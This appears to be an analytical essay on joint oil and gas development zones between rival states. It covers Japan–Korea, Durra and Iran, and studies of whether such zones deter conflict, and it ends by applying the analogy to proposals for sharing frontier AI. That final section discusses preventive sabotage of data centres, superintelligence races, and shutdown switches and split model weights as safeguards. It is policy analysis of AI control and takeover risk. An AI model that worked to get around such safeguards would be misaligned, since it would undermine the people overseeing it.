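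The joint commission met in Tokyo in September 2024 for the first time since 1985. The meeting produced no concrete measures, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, Japan at crossroads over future of continental shelf development project* (2025). As the June date approached, South Korean officials thought Japan might hold off because relations were friendly and the two countries were marking 60 years of diplomatic ties.

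Neither government is publicly known to have given notice since. If neither has, June 2028 is no longer a possible end date. A government that gave notice in December 2026 could not leave before December 2029.

Relations between Japan and South Korea have stayed good. *外交青書2026* (2026), the Japanese foreign ministry's annual survey of diplomacy, describes five meetings between the two countries' leaders from June 2025 to January 2026. Its summaries cover subjects such as hydrogen, AI and North Korea but do not mention the joint zone. In May 2026 the two governments agreed to cooperate more closely on energy security and supply chains, according to *Japan and the Republic of Korea Issue Joint Press Release* (2026), from Japan's industry ministry. They can evidently work together on energy without dealing with the zone.

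Shim expects Japan to use the threat of termination to extract concessions. South Korea has the same formal right to leave, but the threat is more credible from the side that expects to gain under current law. South Korea still has some leverage, because Japan would need its agreement to set a boundary after the treaty ended, and drilling before then could breach the duty of restraint. Shim also sees an opportunity for South Korea, because the treaty has prevented it from exploring without Japan's approval. Without the treaty, it could at least carry out some technical work.

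The automatic renewal clause has kept the treaty in force but has not led companies to invest. A licence to produce oil in the zone lasts 30 years, but either government can now end the treaty in three years, and the treaty has no rule for licences that outlast it. Malaysia and Thailand gave companies more security because their arrangement continues after 2029 until the boundary is settled.

### Why the last years are the weakest

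The Japanese–Korean zone has never produced income, so it cannot show whether states become less restrained as an agreement's end date approaches, but simple arithmetic suggests that they would. Suppose a state receives 10 a year from a working zone and could make a one-time gain of 30 by breaking the agreement and taking over a platform. Ignoring discounting, it would give up 200 in future income by doing so with 20 years left, but only 20 with two years left, which is less than the 30 it would gain.

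Its partner can make the same calculation and may act first to avoid being caught unprepared. Each then has reason to distrust the other earlier than its own gains and losses would suggest. A state may also hold back for reasons unrelated to the zone, such as trade or an alliance, which would matter far more between Japan and South Korea than any gas.

An open-ended treaty has no known last day, but a notice clause lets either side set one. With the figures above, three years' notice leaves exactly 30 at stake on the day a state announces its departure. After that day, the amount at stake is less than the state could gain by cheating. Ten years' notice would leave 100 at stake on the day of the announcement and give the partners more time to negotiate. But it would also tie a state for longer to an arrangement it considered unfair, which might make it less willing to sign.

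### China's claim to part of the Japanese–Korean zone

A treaty between two states cannot extinguish the claim of a third. China protested days after Japan and South Korea signed their treaty in 1974, because it claimed part of the seabed they had agreed to share. China did not retaliate, but Xue writes that opposition parties in Japan's parliament used the protests as an excuse to block ratification for four years.

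Japan maintained that the zone stopped at its median line with China. This did not satisfy China, which relies on natural prolongation instead. South Korea uses the same principle against Japan, so its best argument for keeping a large share of the zone also helps China. In December 2012, China and South Korea sent the United Nations submissions claiming that their continental shelves extend to the Okinawa Trough.

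The 1974 treaty has no clause on third claimants. Its without-prejudice clause protects only the positions of "the respective Parties", although China does not need the protection of a treaty it never signed. More important, the treaty gives China no way to take part or receive a share. If the treaty ended, a general settlement would have to include China, and Shim expects that the three countries would have to negotiate over the area. China's deep disputes with Japan would make that difficult. Seo reports that one of China's gas platforms already stands near the joint zone.

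States can at least promise to deal with a third country's claim later. When Thailand and Vietnam agreed on a sea boundary in 1997, they promised to negotiate with Malaysia over a small area inside the Malaysia–Thailand zone that all three claimed. The three have yet to announce a settlement, but gas production has continued in the rest of the zone. Such a promise is easier to keep when the disputed area is small and the partners do not depend on it.

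### Iran and the Durra gas field

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, as partners, have come much closer to confrontation with a third claimant, Iran, over the Durra gas field in the northern Persian Gulf. Iran calls the field Arash. It lies in waters whose resources Saudi Arabia and Kuwait share. Iran and Kuwait granted overlapping offshore concessions there in the 1960s and have never agreed on a sea boundary. The field holds an estimated 220 billion cubic metres of recoverable gas, about one and a half times as much as Greater Sunrise.

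Iran began drilling at the field around 2000 but stopped after Kuwait and Saudi Arabia objected. Iran's rival claim gave the two countries a reason to settle their own sea boundary, which they had left open for decades. They did so in July 2000 and confirmed that they would share the resources on both sides of it.

In March 2022 Kuwait and Saudi Arabia agreed to develop Durra together. They planned to produce 84,000 barrels of condensate and a billion cubic feet (about 28 million cubic metres) of gas a day, which is more gas than the Malaysia–Thailand zone can produce now. Iran called the agreement illegal because it excluded Iran. Iranian officials have claimed about 40 per cent of the field. If Iran received that much, each partner's share would fall from 50 per cent to 30 per cent.

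Kuwait and Saudi Arabia invited Iran to negotiate a boundary with them as a single party. This prevented Iran from playing one off against the other, but it also gave each partner a veto. A concession acceptable to one could fail because the other rejected it, which made it harder to satisfy Iran.

The dispute intensified in 2023, even though Iran and Saudi Arabia had restored diplomatic relations that March. Iran announced it was ready to drill. Kuwait's oil minister replied in July that Kuwait would start work without waiting for a boundary with Iran, and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia declared that they alone owned the field's resources. Iran's claim is much older than the joint ownership, but the plan to produce gas made the claim urgent and gave Iran two opponents committed to the same position.

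The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 has ended any prospect of early talks. By August, Kuwait's oil sector had been largely paralysed for months because its exports could not get through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Arab News' *‘Biggest crisis for oil sector’* (2026). MEED's *Dorra gas contract awards show resolve of project owners* (2026), published on 21 August, reports that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia still awarded contracts for the Durra field during the conflict, and interprets the spending as a show of resolve. The two countries also have a practical reason to continue, because they want most of the gas for their own power stations and industry. Unlike Kuwait's crude exports, that gas would not have to pass through the strait.

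Less than two weeks later, Iran attacked Kuwait with missiles and drones, which Kuwait's air defences intercepted. According to Arab News' *Kuwait says Iran's continued aggression a 'direct threat' to its security* (2026), Iran was retaliating against American allies after US strikes and said it was targeting American bases in Kuwait. The attack is not evidence that Iran was fighting over gas. But it showed contractors what Iran could do to a platform at Durra, and the contracts do not settle who owns the seabed beneath it.

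## What the comparative studies show about conflict

Individual zones provide little clear evidence about conflict, because most of the partners were at peace anyway and had other reasons to stay that way. Three studies have compared many agreements, but only Meierding counted clashes. Xue and O'Brien mainly examined which states sign agreements and whether they carry them out, which bears less directly on conflict.

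### Five agreements between rivals

Meierding listed 45 agreements between governments, dating from 1958 to 2014, to develop oil or gas together. The list includes unitization agreements as well as joint development. To find the hard cases, Meierding used a handbook of strategic rivals, meaning states that regard each other as threatening enemies and competitors. Only five of the 45 agreements were between rivals:

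- North and South Yemen (1988)
- Guinea-Bissau and Senegal (1993)
- Argentina and the United Kingdom (1995)
- Equatorial Guinea and Gabon (2004)
- China and Japan (2008)

Four of these covered the seabed, and the Yemeni one covered land. All five were informal, meaning no legislature had to ratify them and they contained no enforceable penalties.

Meierding then looked for militarized disputes over oil or gas while the agreements were in place, counting threats and displays of force as well as its use. Meierding found none and concluded that such agreements deter clashes over oil, most likely by discouraging either side from drilling alone.

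That explanation fits two of the cases badly. The Falkland Islands licensed exploration alone and China developed gas alone, so the calm depended on Argentina and Japan choosing not to respond with force. Argentina made the same choice after it left the declaration in 2007.

The timing of the agreements may also make them look more effective than they were. Governments often negotiate after a scare, and unusually tense periods tend to be followed by calmer ones with or without an agreement. Gabon's defence minister landed on a contested island in February 2003, 17 months before the memorandum with Equatorial Guinea. Chinese warships appeared at the Chunxiao field three years before the understanding with Japan.

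### How much 32 quiet years can prove

Guinea-Bissau and Senegal stopped being rivals when they signed, and the two Yemens soon became one country. Only the other three pairs therefore test whether an agreement restrains rivals. By December 2016, when Meierding revised the article, they had spent about 32 years under agreement.

| Pair | Period counted | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina–United Kingdom | September 1995 to March 2007 | 11.5 |
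| Equatorial Guinea–Gabon | July 2004 to December 2016 | 12.4 |
| China–Japan | June 2008 to December 2016 | 8.5 |
| Total | | 32.4 |

Suppose the agreements had no effect at all, and each pair had a 3 per cent chance of a clash over oil in any year. The chance of no clash in 32 years would be

0.97³² ≈ 0.38

Zero clashes would therefore occur by chance 38 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly treat a result as surprising if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Zero clashes would meet that standard only if the yearly risk without an agreement were about 9 per cent or higher.

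The evidence may be even more limited, because the dispute dataset that Meierding cites ends in 2010 and so covers only about 20 of the 32 years.

| Yearly risk of a clash | Chance of none in 32 years | Chance of none in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 82% |
| 3% | 38% | 54% |
| 5% | 19% | 36% |
| 9% | 5% | 15% |

The 3 per cent figure is a reasonable starting point. *The ICOW Maritime Claims Data Set* records disputes over the use of the sea in Europe and the Western Hemisphere from 1900 to 2001. It contains 95 militarized disputes in 3,228 pair-years (one pair of states observed for one year), or about 2.9 per cent a year. Rivals probably run a higher risk than the average pair with a maritime claim. But many of those disputes were about fishing or navigation, so a count of clashes over oil alone would be lower.

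The calculation also treats every year as independent, but clashes come in clusters with long gaps between them, so a quiet run of this length is even less surprising than the table suggests.

More years would strengthen the evidence only a little. If the calm lasted until the International Court of Justice ruled on Equatorial Guinea and Gabon in 2025, and until late 2026 for China and Japan, the total would be about 51 years. At a 3 per cent annual risk, there would still be about a 21 per cent chance of a clean record by luck alone.

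Meierding's finding is thus consistent with either a strong effect or none. The study also lacks a comparison group of rivals that dispute oil but have no agreement. Meierding cites the 2014 confrontation between China and Vietnam as the kind of incident that agreements prevented, but one incident cannot show how often such clashes happen.

### Peace and the zone in a single bargain

Meierding found joint development of the resources in only two of the five cases. In both cases, the rivals made peace before signing or at the same time.

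In 1960, Portugal and France agreed on a sea boundary between their colonies, which became Guinea-Bissau and Senegal. The two states disagreed about the boundary after Guinea-Bissau became independent in the 1970s, and talks that began in 1977 failed. In 1989 an arbitral tribunal upheld the 1960 agreement. Guinea-Bissau rejected the ruling and went to the International Court of Justice, and Meierding dates the rivalry from then.

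The two governments settled in 1993 by creating a triangular zone on both sides of the 1960 line, covering fish as well as oil and gas. They added a second agreement in 1995. O'Brien observes that Senegal made a considerable concession, since the only known oil was on its side of the line.

Meierding concludes that reconciliation made the sharing possible. But the same agreement ended the rivalry and created the zone, so neither clearly came first. Guinea-Bissau had already lost in arbitration and might not have accepted the boundary without a share of the resources beyond it. If so, the zone helped end the rivalry, which is more encouraging for joint zones than Meierding's conclusion, although the effect would have come from the promise of a share and not from income received.

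The joint work was also modest. The two countries began issuing exploration permits in 2006, and over the next decade companies did surveys and drilled exploratory wells. Meierding counts this as joint development, but O'Brien lists the zone's implementation as unclear.

The order of events is clearer in Yemen, where the north and south had begun to merge before the oil agreement. Their rivalry began in 1967, when the south became independent from Britain. Its Marxist government challenged the legitimacy of the northern regime, each side supported the other's dissidents, and border clashes increased in the late 1970s. The unification pledge of April 1988 referred to joint commissions that already existed and called for a timetable for drafting a common constitution. The oil agreement followed seven months later as one part of the merger.

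North and South Yemen unified in May 1990, and the unified state later developed the oil. Because they were no longer separate states, datasets of conflicts between states leave out the civil war that northern and southern forces fought in 1994.

### Why agreements fail

Xue studied 19 agreements from 1958 to 2008 using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for sets of cases too small for ordinary statistics. The researcher marks each possible cause of failure as present or absent in each case. A cause is necessary for failure if every failed case has it, and sufficient if every case that has it failed.

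Xue tested six possible causes:

- low oil prices
- partners that already produce enough energy for themselves
- domestic opposition
- worsening relations between the partners
- intervention by a third state
- disagreement over the details of the project

An agreement counted as a failure if the partners made no substantial progress within five years of it taking effect, or if one or both cancelled it. Seven of the 19 agreements failed. Xue reports that worsening relations were the only necessary condition for failure, with a perfect score of 1.0, and were also sufficient.

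The perfect score depends on leaving out two of the seven failures. Vietnam and Cambodia's 1982 agreement had the same combination of causes as the Japanese–South Korean zone, which Xue does not count as a failure. Colombia and Jamaica's 1993 agreement had the same combination as three others that did not fail. The method cannot use cases with the same causes but opposite outcomes, so Xue removed both failures and discussed them separately. In both cases, relations between the two countries had not worsened.

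Removing such cases is normal in this method, and there is a reason to treat Vietnam and Cambodia differently, since their agreement was mainly about confirming who owned certain islands. But a claim about what all failures have in common has to account for every failure. Worsening relations were present in five of the seven, which gives a score of 0.71, below Xue's own threshold of 0.75 for a reliable score.

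Two of the remaining five cases are also doubtful. One is the Abu Musa agreement, under which Iran's landing was part of the deal and the two sides later shared income. The other is Malaysia and Thailand's 1979 memorandum, which Xue treats separately from the 1990 agreement that completed it. The evidence that relations worsened after the memorandum is a Malaysian map of December 1979, a Thai protest the following April and a quarrel over fishing. But the officials who negotiated the 1990 agreement blamed the delay in completing it on contracts and oil law. That leaves three firm cases: Argentina and Britain, Thailand and Cambodia, and China and Japan.

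Xue also lists five combinations of causes that always lead to failure, but the third, domestic opposition together with intervention by a third state, contradicts the study's own data. Malaysia and Thailand's 1990 agreement had both and succeeded. The printed rule is probably missing a "not", because domestic opposition *without* such intervention does fit the data. The error does not affect the finding on worsening relations.

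It is harder to tell when relations have worsened. Xue used figures to measure oil prices and energy independence, but counted the other four causes as present if research papers, news reports or other online sources documented them. Writers look for signs of trouble after an agreement collapses and may overlook similar trouble between partners whose project continues.

The 1967 agreement between Iran and Iraq shows how much the findings depend on coding. Xue records it as a success with no worsening of relations. Yet Iran renounced the treaty on the two countries' river boundary in 1969, and they were at war from 1980 to 1988. Xue gives no details of what they shared, and the agreement is not among Meierding's five or O'Brien's 27 zones. If it ever operated, it would be a sixth agreement between rivals, and it did not keep them from war.

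Even where relations clearly worsened, the decline may have been a result of the agreement's failure rather than its cause. In four of the five cases, Xue traces the deterioration to the boundary dispute that the agreement was meant to set aside. China and Japan quarrelled over what their 2008 understanding meant, and Meierding describes the Anglo-Argentine declaration as a source of friction.

### Which states sign

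Simple comparisons between states with and without a joint zone can mislead because the states chose whether to sign. An invented example shows how. Suppose 100 pairs of neighbours are friendly, with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a clash, and 100 are hostile, with a 5 per cent risk. Twenty friendly pairs and four hostile pairs sign agreements that have no effect whatever. The average risk is then

- with an agreement: (20 × 1% + 4 × 5%) / 24 ≈ 1.7%
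- without one: (80 × 1% + 96 × 5%) / 176 ≈ 3.2%

The agreements would seem to cut the risk almost in half, although all they did was attract friendlier states.

O'Brien's thesis covers 447 pairs of maritime neighbours between 1946 and 2016. Most never signed a joint zone agreement, so the thesis can compare the pairs that signed with those that did not. O'Brien estimated the yearly chance of an agreement at 0.05 per cent for pairs with neither oil nor an open dispute, 0.26 per cent for pairs with one of the two, and 1.26 per cent for pairs with both. States therefore tend to sign where they have something valuable to dispute, which would make joint zones look more dangerous than other waters.

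The evidence that friendlier states sign more often is weak. O'Brien found no significant link between signing and trade, similar voting at the United Nations, or a related dispute over land. But the data contain only 29 signings in 15,746 pair-years, and UN votes are a crude measure of friendship, so a link could still exist. Meierding counted five agreements between rivals out of 45, but judging whether rivals sign less often would also require knowing what share of neighbours with oil to divide were rivals.

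Many of the partners had little to fight about. Of the 27 zones O'Brien studied, 13 began during an open dispute, eight began where claims overlapped but neither state was pressing them publicly, and six began where there was no dispute.

O'Brien could establish whether governments put the agreement into effect in 23 of the 27 cases, and in 15 of those they did. Sorting O'Brien's cases by the state of the dispute gives this picture:

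| Dispute when the states signed | Put into effect | Not put into effect | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Latent or none | 9 | 3 | 2 |

If Abu Musa counted as a working arrangement, the first row would be seven and four. Agreements seem to do somewhat better where there is less to dispute, but with so few cases the gap could easily be due to chance.

O'Brien also concludes that zones meant to build confidence between disputing states have consistently failed to do so. The examples are again Argentina and Britain, and China and Japan. The thesis does not record the motives behind all 27 agreements, so it is hard to know how many other zones had the same aim. Because all three studies rely heavily on the same two failures, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

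O'Brien's more hopeful finding is that 11 of the 27 agreements came with a boundary settlement, or nearly so. A share of the oil can compensate a state that accepts less seabed than it wanted. O'Brien thinks this is the most likely explanation for the zone that France and Spain created in 1974. Miyoshi's view is that the Australia–Indonesia and Malaysia–Vietnam zones had no boundary, which would reduce the count to nine. A zone that helps settle a boundary may make a lasting contribution to peace, but any later calm could come from the boundary rather than the sharing.

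### Newer work on oil discoveries

Recent quantitative research has concentrated on how disputes start. Kikuta (2026), in *Claimability in International Relations*, tested whether oil and gas discoveries make neighbours more likely to clash. The main difficulty is that governments decide where to drill, and may do so based on how safe an area is. Kikuta therefore used records of more than 600,000 exploratory wells to compare places where companies had drilled similar numbers. Among such places, finding a giant field is largely a matter of luck.

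The study covers 777 pairs of neighbouring states from 1946 to 2012, which had a militarized dispute in about 4.6 per cent of pair-years. A giant discovery in an area that both states could plausibly claim raised the yearly chance of a dispute by 11.69 percentage points, and the effect lasted for decades. Discoveries elsewhere had no noticeable effect. Most of the increase came from minor clashes, and wars did not increase.

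The main weakness of this evidence for joint zones is that few of the discoveries were at sea. Kikuta's estimate for disputed seas is the largest of the three types of disputed area, but it is very imprecise. China and Japan affect the overall result more than any other pair, although it holds without them.

Kikuta's figure may not apply to Meierding's three pairs. If it did, their risk without an agreement would be well above 9 per cent, and their clean record would be hard to attribute to luck. But Kikuta counts militarized disputes on any subject, while Meierding counted only those over oil and gas, so confrontations near the Senkaku Islands would count only for Kikuta. It is also uncertain whether the other two pairs had a giant discovery in the waters they disputed.

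Kikuta also found that giant discoveries in disputed areas were followed by a military build-up but did not raise the two states' oil production or government revenue. This supports the first premise of the argument for sharing, that a field is worth much more in peace than in dispute.

O'Brien estimated that known oil near an unsettled boundary roughly doubles the yearly chance of a new dispute, from 0.5 to 1.1 per cent. In *Dangerous Development* (2025), LaSpisa found that new maritime claims are more likely after an offshore discovery, especially before production begins. If clashes follow the same pattern, the danger is greatest before a joint zone earns any revenue.

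Yüksel (2024), in *The Law Behind Dispute Onset*, argues that uncertainty about the rules encourages states to make excessive claims, which leads to more boundary disputes. A comparison of zones from different decades would have to account for how uncertain the law was at the time. None of this newer research compares disputed waters with and without a joint zone.

### Testing the three effects separately

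The modest claim that a zone removes a trigger for clashes has the best support. Kikuta's results suggest that such a trigger exists, and Meierding found no clashes over oil while the agreements lasted. The support is still weak, because luck or the timing of the agreements could explain the lack of clashes.

A better study would compare disputed waters that have a joint zone, only a moratorium on drilling, or neither, matched on oil discoveries and earlier clashes. Militarized disputes are too rare to be a good measure. If the yearly risk of one is 3 per cent and a zone halves it, researchers would need nearly 900 pair-years under a zone to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, even with a very large comparison group. O'Brien's 27 zones total roughly 1,000 pair-years, but that includes agreements that nobody carried out and friendly partners whose risk was probably far below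 3 per cent.

Coast guards obstruct survey ships and rigs more often than states have militarized disputes over them, and vessel-tracking data can show many of these obstructions. If joint development zones remove a trigger for conflict, obstruction should become less common inside a zone after the states sign the agreement, and should change less in disputed waters nearby.

The idea that rivals avoid conflict for fear of losing shared oil income remains almost untested. The three pairs in Meierding's study that stayed rivals never shared any oil income, so that fear cannot explain their restraint. The closest case to a test is Abu Musa, where Iranian speedboats attacked vessels at the shared field in 1988.

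Kikuta's reliance on luck in drilling suggests comparing partners that found gas in their joint zone, as Malaysia and Thailand did, with partners that drilled and found nothing worth producing, as Japan and South Korea did. Both groups were willing to sign and to explore, so they should be more alike than states with and without zones. If income from a zone deters conflict, the partners that found gas should have shown more restraint afterwards in disputes unrelated to oil. But there are few zones, and a discovery also gives the partners more to fight over, so the comparison would need support from government archives.

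The evidence on the third effect, a general improvement in relations, is discouraging for hostile states. Agreements between them have mostly stalled, and the exceptions came with a wider political settlement. But this evidence concerns zones that never worked, so it does not show whether running a gas project together for years brings friendlier neighbours closer, as officials from the Malaysia–Thailand zone believe.

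Researchers could compare how cooperation on policing or fisheries developed in these pairs and in equally friendly pairs without a zone. Measuring from the date of signing would mix the effects of the political agreement with those of working together. Malaysia and Thailand would make a good first case because they signed in 1979, set up their joint authority in 1991 and produced their first gas in 2005. An improvement that began after 1991 would suggest that the joint work helped, while one that began only after 2005 would suggest that the gas revenue did.

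## Proposals for rival states to share frontier AI

Several writers have proposed that states share frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems and the computing power and staff that produce them. One of their reasons resembles the argument for joint zones. If a country seemed about to gain a decisive lead through AI, a rival might attack its data centres, where companies train and run AI models. A rival with a secure share of the benefits would have less reason to attack.

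### The fear of a preventive attack

Leading AI companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost all intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

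The fear is that a lead in AI could grow very fast. Once AI systems can do AI research without human help, each generation could build the next, and a country that reached that point a few months early might leave the others far behind. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that the leader might then develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and that no promise of good behaviour would reassure its rivals. This is the problem in Fearon's model of preventive attack, but with a much larger and faster shift in power than oil revenue could cause.

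Data centres also make good targets. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to say which steps they will not tolerate, such as fully automated AI research, and to escalate gradually if a rival goes ahead.

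Critics doubt that this would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether any country could gain a decisive lead when American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress, so they might attack too early or too late. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years, according to most projections.

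Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND raised the more basic objection that a state that halts its AI programme under the threat of sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage happened. If superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state that has a one in five chance of reaching it before saboteurs succeed, racing is worth 20 and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat alone does not make the state stop. If it could count on a share worth 25 in return for stopping, stopping would be the better choice. Deterrence and sharing could therefore support each other.

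States might not openly attack a rival's AI programme. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that cyberattacks could destroy a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the United States and China are the two leaders in AI. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

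Some proposals try to reduce the danger without sharing anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed safely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would make AI infrastructure more resilient, so that states would have less to fear from coming second. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint.

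### An AGI project owned by the United States and its allies

The most detailed plan for shared ownership is MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. Earlier writers had often suggested copying the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to own a global satellite network, is a better model because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

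Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this idea into a draft treaty, which its author describes as almost certainly wrong in its details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban other large training runs on their territory unless the project approved them. Ownership would be divided as follows:

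| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| On sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Only governments could vote, and their votes would be based on their ownership shares, so the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and which values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

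The two-thirds vote might not restrain the United States. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree is the effective check, but the draft treaty text omits it.

The plan also includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) and divide them among the founders. Using the weights would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

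Under Forethought's proposal, China could join but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. Forethought also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Non-members could still be in good standing if they attacked no member and did not train very large models without permission. Countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, restricted access to the AI and a promise that members would not use it to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from AI-related trade.

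China would receive just under 1 per cent of the project for free. The project would divide half of the 10 per cent equally among countries and half by population, and China has about 17 per cent of the world's people. Even if China bought everything on sale, it could not block a major decision alone. Timor-Leste was unwilling to settle for 18 per cent of Greater Sunrise, although Australia was no military threat to it.

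The plan is therefore better suited to sharing among allies than to reassuring a rival. Forethought says the plan would create a monopoly on AGI largely controlled by the United States. It expects the main benefits to be more time to develop AGI carefully and less risk that one country's leader could use AGI to become a dictator. It also accepts that an allied project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

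*Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that if one country led alone, others could demand its model weights by threatening to go to war or cut off chipmaking supplies. A consortium that included the whole supply chain would be harder to threaten. But an excluded rival would then have fewer ways to bargain before resorting to an attack.

### A laboratory run by the United States and China

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries develop AI together from the start. The plan is meant to address the danger that the country falling behind in a race might attack the leader. They reject AI disarmament because it would mean giving up new medicines, scientific progress and great wealth, whereas cutting nuclear arsenals frees money for better uses.

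Goldstein and Salib note that a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader in AI could let its rival catch up at once. But they argue that a promise to share every new model would not be credible, because either country could secretly keep a better one for itself. They therefore want the US and Chinese governments to jointly create the best AI laboratory in the world. It might combine staff and technology from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, under a name such as "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would pay enough to attract the best researchers from both countries.

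The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power used to run AI, since a country that could run only a few copies would gain little from having the same model. The country with more chips would have to give up more to reach an equal split.

A joint zone gives rivals a shared income, while the joint laboratory is meant to keep either of them from pulling ahead. If it stayed ahead of every national laboratory, neither rival would expect to grow weaker, which would remove the motive for a preventive attack.

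Goldstein and Salib do not explain who would run the laboratory or what would happen if the governments disagreed. Malaysia and Thailand agreed in an evening to share a gas project equally, but took eleven years to settle such questions. An AI laboratory would have to decide what to build and when to release it, and if the governments deadlocked for even a few months, it could lose the lead on which the plan depends.

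### A deposit that the leader would forfeit

Guarantees and shared benefits could also reassure a rival without joint ownership. Hendrycks and colleagues expect negotiated benefit-sharing to come after tensions have eased. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries, before tensions ease, that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to destroy them.

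One of their more speculative ideas is escrow, in which an independent third party holds American money or other assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States would own and run its AI alone. The rival would get no income or vote, only evidence that the United States could lose its chips if it attacked.

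Patell and Guest identify three problems:

- If the United States got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack.
- A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country made vastly richer by AI.
- The United States might use its new military power to take the assets back by force.

They think escrow would probably fail if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But a rival would probably be unsure. It might see a 50 per cent chance of each of three things: that AI can give such power, that the United States would then get it first, and that the United States would then use it to attack. The overall risk of a US attack would be 12.5 per cent. If escrow halved the chance that the United States would use its power to attack, the overall risk would fall to 6.25 per cent, which might be low enough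 to keep the rival from launching a desperate attack.

| | Allied project | US–China laboratory | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would own the AI | The US (52%) and other investors | The US and China together | The US |
| Who would decide | The US on most matters, six of nine founders on major ones | Left open | The US, with a third party holding the deposit |
| Would rivals be members? | China could join, but not as a founder | Yes | No |
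| What a rival would get | A small share of profits, limited access and a promise | The same base model and about half the computing power to run it | A deposit that the US would lose by attacking |

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to much less than any of these plans propose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, suggested in September 2026 that a deal on AI would be simple, "like a one-page document". *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article reposted by ChinaTechNews, disagreed, noting that the two countries had held no official AI talks since 2024. Thailand and Cambodia's memorandum was also very short and never led to a joint zone.

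Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The governments planned the next exchange for November. These commitments do not require either government to share technology or income, but the incident channel could help prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack.

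### How far frontier AI resembles a disputed oilfield

Neither Forethought nor Goldstein and Salib mention joint development zones, and nobody appears to have applied the record of these zones to AI. The comparison is an analogy. Frontier AI differs from an oilfield in important ways, but the bargaining problems are similar in several respects.

Conflict could destroy much of what the two sides want. Missiles could wreck a gas platform at Durra or a data centre. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could cut off supplies to both sides. The risk of such losses leaves room for a deal that both prefer to fighting, but it does not guarantee restraint. Iran attacked vessels at the Mubarak field despite its half share of the revenue.

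Both industries also depend on outside companies that need some certainty before they invest. Greater Sunrise stayed undeveloped partly because companies had no secure legal basis for investing billions of dollars. Forethought expects the largest AI training run to cost US$1 trillion by the end of the decade. It suggests that governments commit to buying chips years ahead so that the American chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can safely expand. The new 35-year contract in the Malaysia–Thailand zone gives gas companies similar security.

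This dependence can help weaker countries bargain. Timor-Leste raised its share of Greater Sunrise by withholding ratification that the project needed. Forethought suggests that the countries in the chip supply chain could likewise threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking machines unless the United States shared control of AGI. China could use the same tactic only to the extent that the American AI industry needed something from it.

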